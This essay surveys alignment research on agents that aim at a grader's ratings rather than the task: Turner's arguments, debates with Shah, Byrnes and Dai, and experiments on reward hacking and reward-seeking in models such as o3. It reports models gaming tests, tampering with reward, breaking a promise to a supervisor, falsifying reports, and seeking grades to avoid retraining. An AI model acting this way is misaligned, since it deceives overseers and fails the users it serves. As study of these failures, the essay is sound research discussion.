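In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022) consider a design with two parts. An actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. The grader can be a learned judge, a person or a formula, and it rates a plan before anyone carries it out. The actor's only aim is to find the plan p with the highest rating G:

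$$p^* = \arg\max_p\, G(p)$$

Their argument against this design has four steps:

1. The actor looks for the plan that the grader rates highest and cares about nothing else.
2. The space of possible plans is enormous, and some of those plans would mislead the grader into giving a very high rating.
3. People cannot build a grader that rates every plan in that space correctly.
4. A capable enough actor will therefore find a misleading plan and prefer it to an honest one, because its rating is higher.

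The space grows quickly. With ten possible actions at each step, there are already 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps.

Turner and Baker illustrate the argument with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She can make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. Either way, he does his homework at first. As a son who cares about her ratings gets cleverer, he studies how his mother arrives at them. He may eventually discover that if he writes a strange sequence of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head to one side, his model of her returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. A son who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a plan.

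Choosing the highest-rated option always carries some risk of this kind, known as the optimizer's curse, because that option is more likely than the others to be overrated. Suppose every plan is really worth 8, and the ratings have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-rated of three plans will get about 8.8, the best of a thousand about 11.2 and the best of a million about 12.9. Errors this small merely disappoint the chooser. Turner and Baker worry about the rare plan with an enormous error. Someone comparing three research projects will almost never come across one, but a search over all possible plans will find it, just as a search over all pictures finds the one that a face classifier overrates most.

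They argue that a simpler goal would not help. If the actor wants a high rating for petting dogs, it will look for plans that get the rating without a dog. It doesn't have to tamper with the grader to do this. Even if the rating were whatever Albert Einstein would have said about the plan, some plans would still have misled him.

### Diamonds and ratings of diamonds

In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner (2022) imagines two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds, but he does not expect this of an AI that wants high ratings from a grader of diamond-making plans. That AI would make diamonds only as long as doing so was the best way to get a high rating.

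*Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* ends with a quiz about a man called Bill. In one story, Bill finds his workshop windows broken and his diamonds gone, and he quickly considers whether to call the police. In the other, Bill only wants to believe that he has diamonds, so he studies neuroscience to get better at deluding himself. According to the essay, only the second Bill is aiming at a rating.

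### Whether planning already involves a grader

The first Bill also compares his options, and it is hard to see how anyone could plan without doing so. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, separated two claims. One is that an agent's program has a part that rates plans. He thought this almost a tautology, since people do what they feel motivated to do. The other is that the agent's model of the world includes this part, and the agent aims to make it return high numbers. This is true of hedonists but not of people in general.

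Turner replied that he found nothing to disagree with. In a note added to the first essay, he explains that he can consider five plans for a day with his brother and choose the one that sounds most fun without aiming at a rating. He would be aiming at a rating only if his whole goal were to find the plan he would rate most fun. The argument is therefore narrower than it first appears, because it does not apply to most ordinary planning.

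Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the distinction was so clear. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds, in which a loop kept altering a plan as long as the changes raised the output of the part that responds to diamonds. To Shah, this looked like a search for high ratings. Turner replied that the agent searches in order to get diamonds and produces highly rated plans as a by-product, and that it would reject a plan it recognised as a way of fooling itself. The difference in motive is real, but it protects the agent only from errors it can recognise.

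Turner conceded that an agent with good values can still be fooled. A commenter called tailcalled imagined the hardworking boy reading about neurosurgery, deciding that an operation would make him work harder, asking a friend to perform it and dying. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said the boy would have made a mistake without looking for one.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also writes about alignment, thought such mistakes might be common. He argued that people have values, yet invent or join cults and crazy ideologies after considering a fairly limited range of ideas, and that a highly capable AI might have to search as much as a whole society does. Turner answered that most such cases involve someone trying to mislead others, but he partly conceded the point when Dai replied that many odd philosophies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions.

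### Fewer plans, better graders

A designer could also weaken the second premise by limiting the plans the agent considers. Turner agrees that the problem should be mild if the agent has few possible actions. He also agrees that no plan can fool a grader that gives 1 to a single listed plan and 0 to everything else, but a designer who can list the right plan doesn't need an agent to find it.

One compromise is to accept any plan whose rating passes a threshold. Another is to quantilise, which means choosing at random from, say, the top 1% of some ordinary range of plans. Turner and Baker doubt that either is enough. Many bad plans may pass the threshold, and nobody knows which range and percentage would give mostly real diamonds. The strength of a KL penalty is hard to choose for much the same reason.

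Byrnes disputed the third premise, arguing that Turner's case applies mainly to simple graders that never change. He said a better grader could keep learning as the range of plans grows, and could mark a plan down for looking suspicious, whatever its predicted consequences. Dai suggested that a grader could also refuse to answer. Turner and Baker had imagined people spending 5,000 years assessing a plan. Dai said he would spend the first 4,999 improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan, and would return an error if he still wasn't sure he could judge it safely.

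Turner and Baker reply that judging a plan is no longer easier than producing one if the producer knows how the grader works and tries to defeat it. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against minds at the actor's level, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. He also advised against adding more graders to patch the design.

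These figures are personal estimates. Shah objected that a grader doesn't have to be right about every possible plan, as long as the agent can't exploit its errors. This seems correct, and it means the third premise depends on the relative abilities of the agent and the grader. The prover-verifier experiments support Shah a little, since some verifiers withstood long attacks, but school mathematics is very different from the plans of the superintelligent actor in Turner's argument.

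### The errors in direct values

Shah objected mainly to the alternative. In a comment on *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, he asked how the mother would instil the right value in her son. She might get a boy who values challenging work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a trainer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds might reward an agent for producing pictures, and the agent might come to value those. An agent might also learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, and might one day fill the universe with quartz.

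To avoid these mistakes, the trainer has to judge correctly what the agent has done. Shah therefore thought both designs faced the same problem of evaluating an agent's plans accurately. If people could do that, they could instil the right values, but they would also have a good grader.

Turner answered that values do not have to be perfect. Shah was happy to ignore the gap between the goals he would give an AI now and those he would endorse after ideal reflection. Turner argued that the gap between what Shah values and which plans Shah would rate highly is much more dangerous, because one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the outcome. A defender of Turner's view added that a designer who uses a grader must make the agent care about the ratings and also make the ratings right for every plan the agent can think of. If the agent is meant to value diamonds directly, the designer only has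 to make it care about diamonds.

This is a good reason not to want an agent that aims at ratings, but it does not show that people can produce one that doesn't. The same defender mentioned the robot that learned backflips from human comparisons, which seems to do them without tracking anyone's opinion. But the gripper that only appeared to grasp an object had presumably learned its movements in the same way, so a robot can learn the wrong thing even if it does not aim at a verdict.

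### What reward does to an agent

A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to act so as to maximise a numerical reward. It is a short step from there to the idea that a well-trained agent will want reward. Turner (2022) disputed this step in *Reward is not the optimization target*. His argument concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, such as proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm in the drawer runs. In its simplest form, the update is

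$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, a is the action the agent took in situation s, r is the reward, r̄ is the average reward and η is the learning rate. The reward is only a multiplier that sets how strongly the update favours or discourages the action. The formula doesn't require the agent to represent r or care about it.

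Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was probably about trash. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. If it wants to put trash away, it has no reason to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their main aim.

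The opposing view has some merit outside this class of methods. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For instance, an agent that uses a learned model to predict the reward of each option may choose an action because of its predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would pursue reward, but he doubts that real trained systems approach that ideal.

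Pretraining created a bigger problem for Turner's argument. In 2022, he thought an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. He withdrew this point in a later essay, because language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Suppose a model reasons that the grader probably checks only the final number, answers accordingly and gets a reward. The update can then strengthen the reasoning about the grader along with everything else that led to the answer. The mechanism Turner described can therefore produce an agent that aims at verdicts, although he still predicts that this won't happen spontaneously.

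### Cheating as a habit

Language models trained on flawed tests often learn to cheat, but this doesn't show that reward is their goal. The later essay distinguishes two behaviours that are both called "reward hacking". In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test outputs into its program. In reward optimisation, a model tries to increase reward as an end in itself. Turner considers nearly all the cheating observed so far to be specification gaming.

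Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic led versions of Claude step by step towards changing their own reward function. By his account, they did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That is good evidence that the training produced little tampering. It is weaker evidence about whether models choose ordinary answers for the sake of the grade, and Turner acknowledges that he knows of no reliable test for that.

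Other experiments test whether cheating spreads. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model cheats by altering files, as in Damani and colleagues' puzzle experiment, so a program can detect every case by comparing the files before and after. The paper reports that the learned cheating carries over to domains outside the training. This could still be a habit, since a model that has learned to alter one kind of file may alter others without considering what any grader would reward.

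*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. It trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. A control group trained on a version without these loopholes. Some models had also trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, so this way of telling a model that cheating is acceptable does not reliably prevent it.

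### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A model that aims at the task and one that aims at the grade behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed to match (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, did the work with OpenAI.

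They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt was a poor test because some models recognised the test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The team instead trained models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described these preferences as facts. In early trials with one preference at a time, models often assumed that everyone else shared it. If a model learned that the grader liked a certain coding style, it might use the style because it thought users liked it too. The final method therefore sets the grader against another authority, such as the company's leadership:

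1. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers option f and the leadership prefers the opposite.
2. Another copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the team compares how often each chooses f.

If R is the share of attempts in which a copy chooses f, the measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where R₁ is for the copy whose grader prefers f and R₂ is for the other. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Using logarithms of the odds makes it possible to compare options that are common with options that are rare.

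Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. They attribute this mainly to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing preference for graders.

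### From an early o3 to a late one

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete a programming task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts:

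| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it learned anything from the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time. The large change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model keep its promise even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

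The team also measured three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model's preference for the grader's style grew during training. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. But of the four main sets of tasks, only two showed a clear increase, and the other two gave mixed results.

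A further comparison used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. It measured how often the models built lists in the style the grader preferred, averaged over the grader's conflicts with three other authorities. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

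The choice of style had nothing to do with cheating. A learned habit of skipping difficult tests would not explain why a model writes its lists differently for a grader, so this is evidence that the model learned something broader. But the effect was much smaller in Kimi, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the model or on how it learned to cheat.

### Reward as an aim, and as a means

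The o3 results are a problem for anyone who took Turner's 2022 essay to mean that training on verdicts won't produce agents that care about verdicts. They fit his revised view much better, since o3 could already reason about graders when reinforcement learning began. They also make his other argument more relevant, because the late checkpoint behaved somewhat like the boy who cares about his mother's ratings, even though nobody designed o3 to care about its grader.

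Højmark and colleagues' definition does not distinguish a model that values high grades for their own sake from one that seeks them to protect another goal, for example by avoiding further training that might change that goal. Both would follow the grader in these tests. They might behave very differently once no grader could affect them, because the second would no longer have a reason to seek high grades.

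Evidence from inside a model may eventually help. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has distinct internal representations for environments that are easier and harder to exploit. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour, but not why the model followed the grader.

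Turner has set a stricter test for reward optimisation. When a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can either get reward without completing the task or complete the task without reward, it must choose the reward more than 70% of the time, in many kinds of task. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving whatever assigns it. The broken promise does not meet this test, because the model that broke it also finished the programming task.

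One of Højmark and colleagues' other examples comes closer. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, while accompanying data showed that a grader would reward an even one. The model chose to satisfy the grader instead of the user. The team selected this transcript by hand, so it shows that a model can make such a choice but not how often it does.
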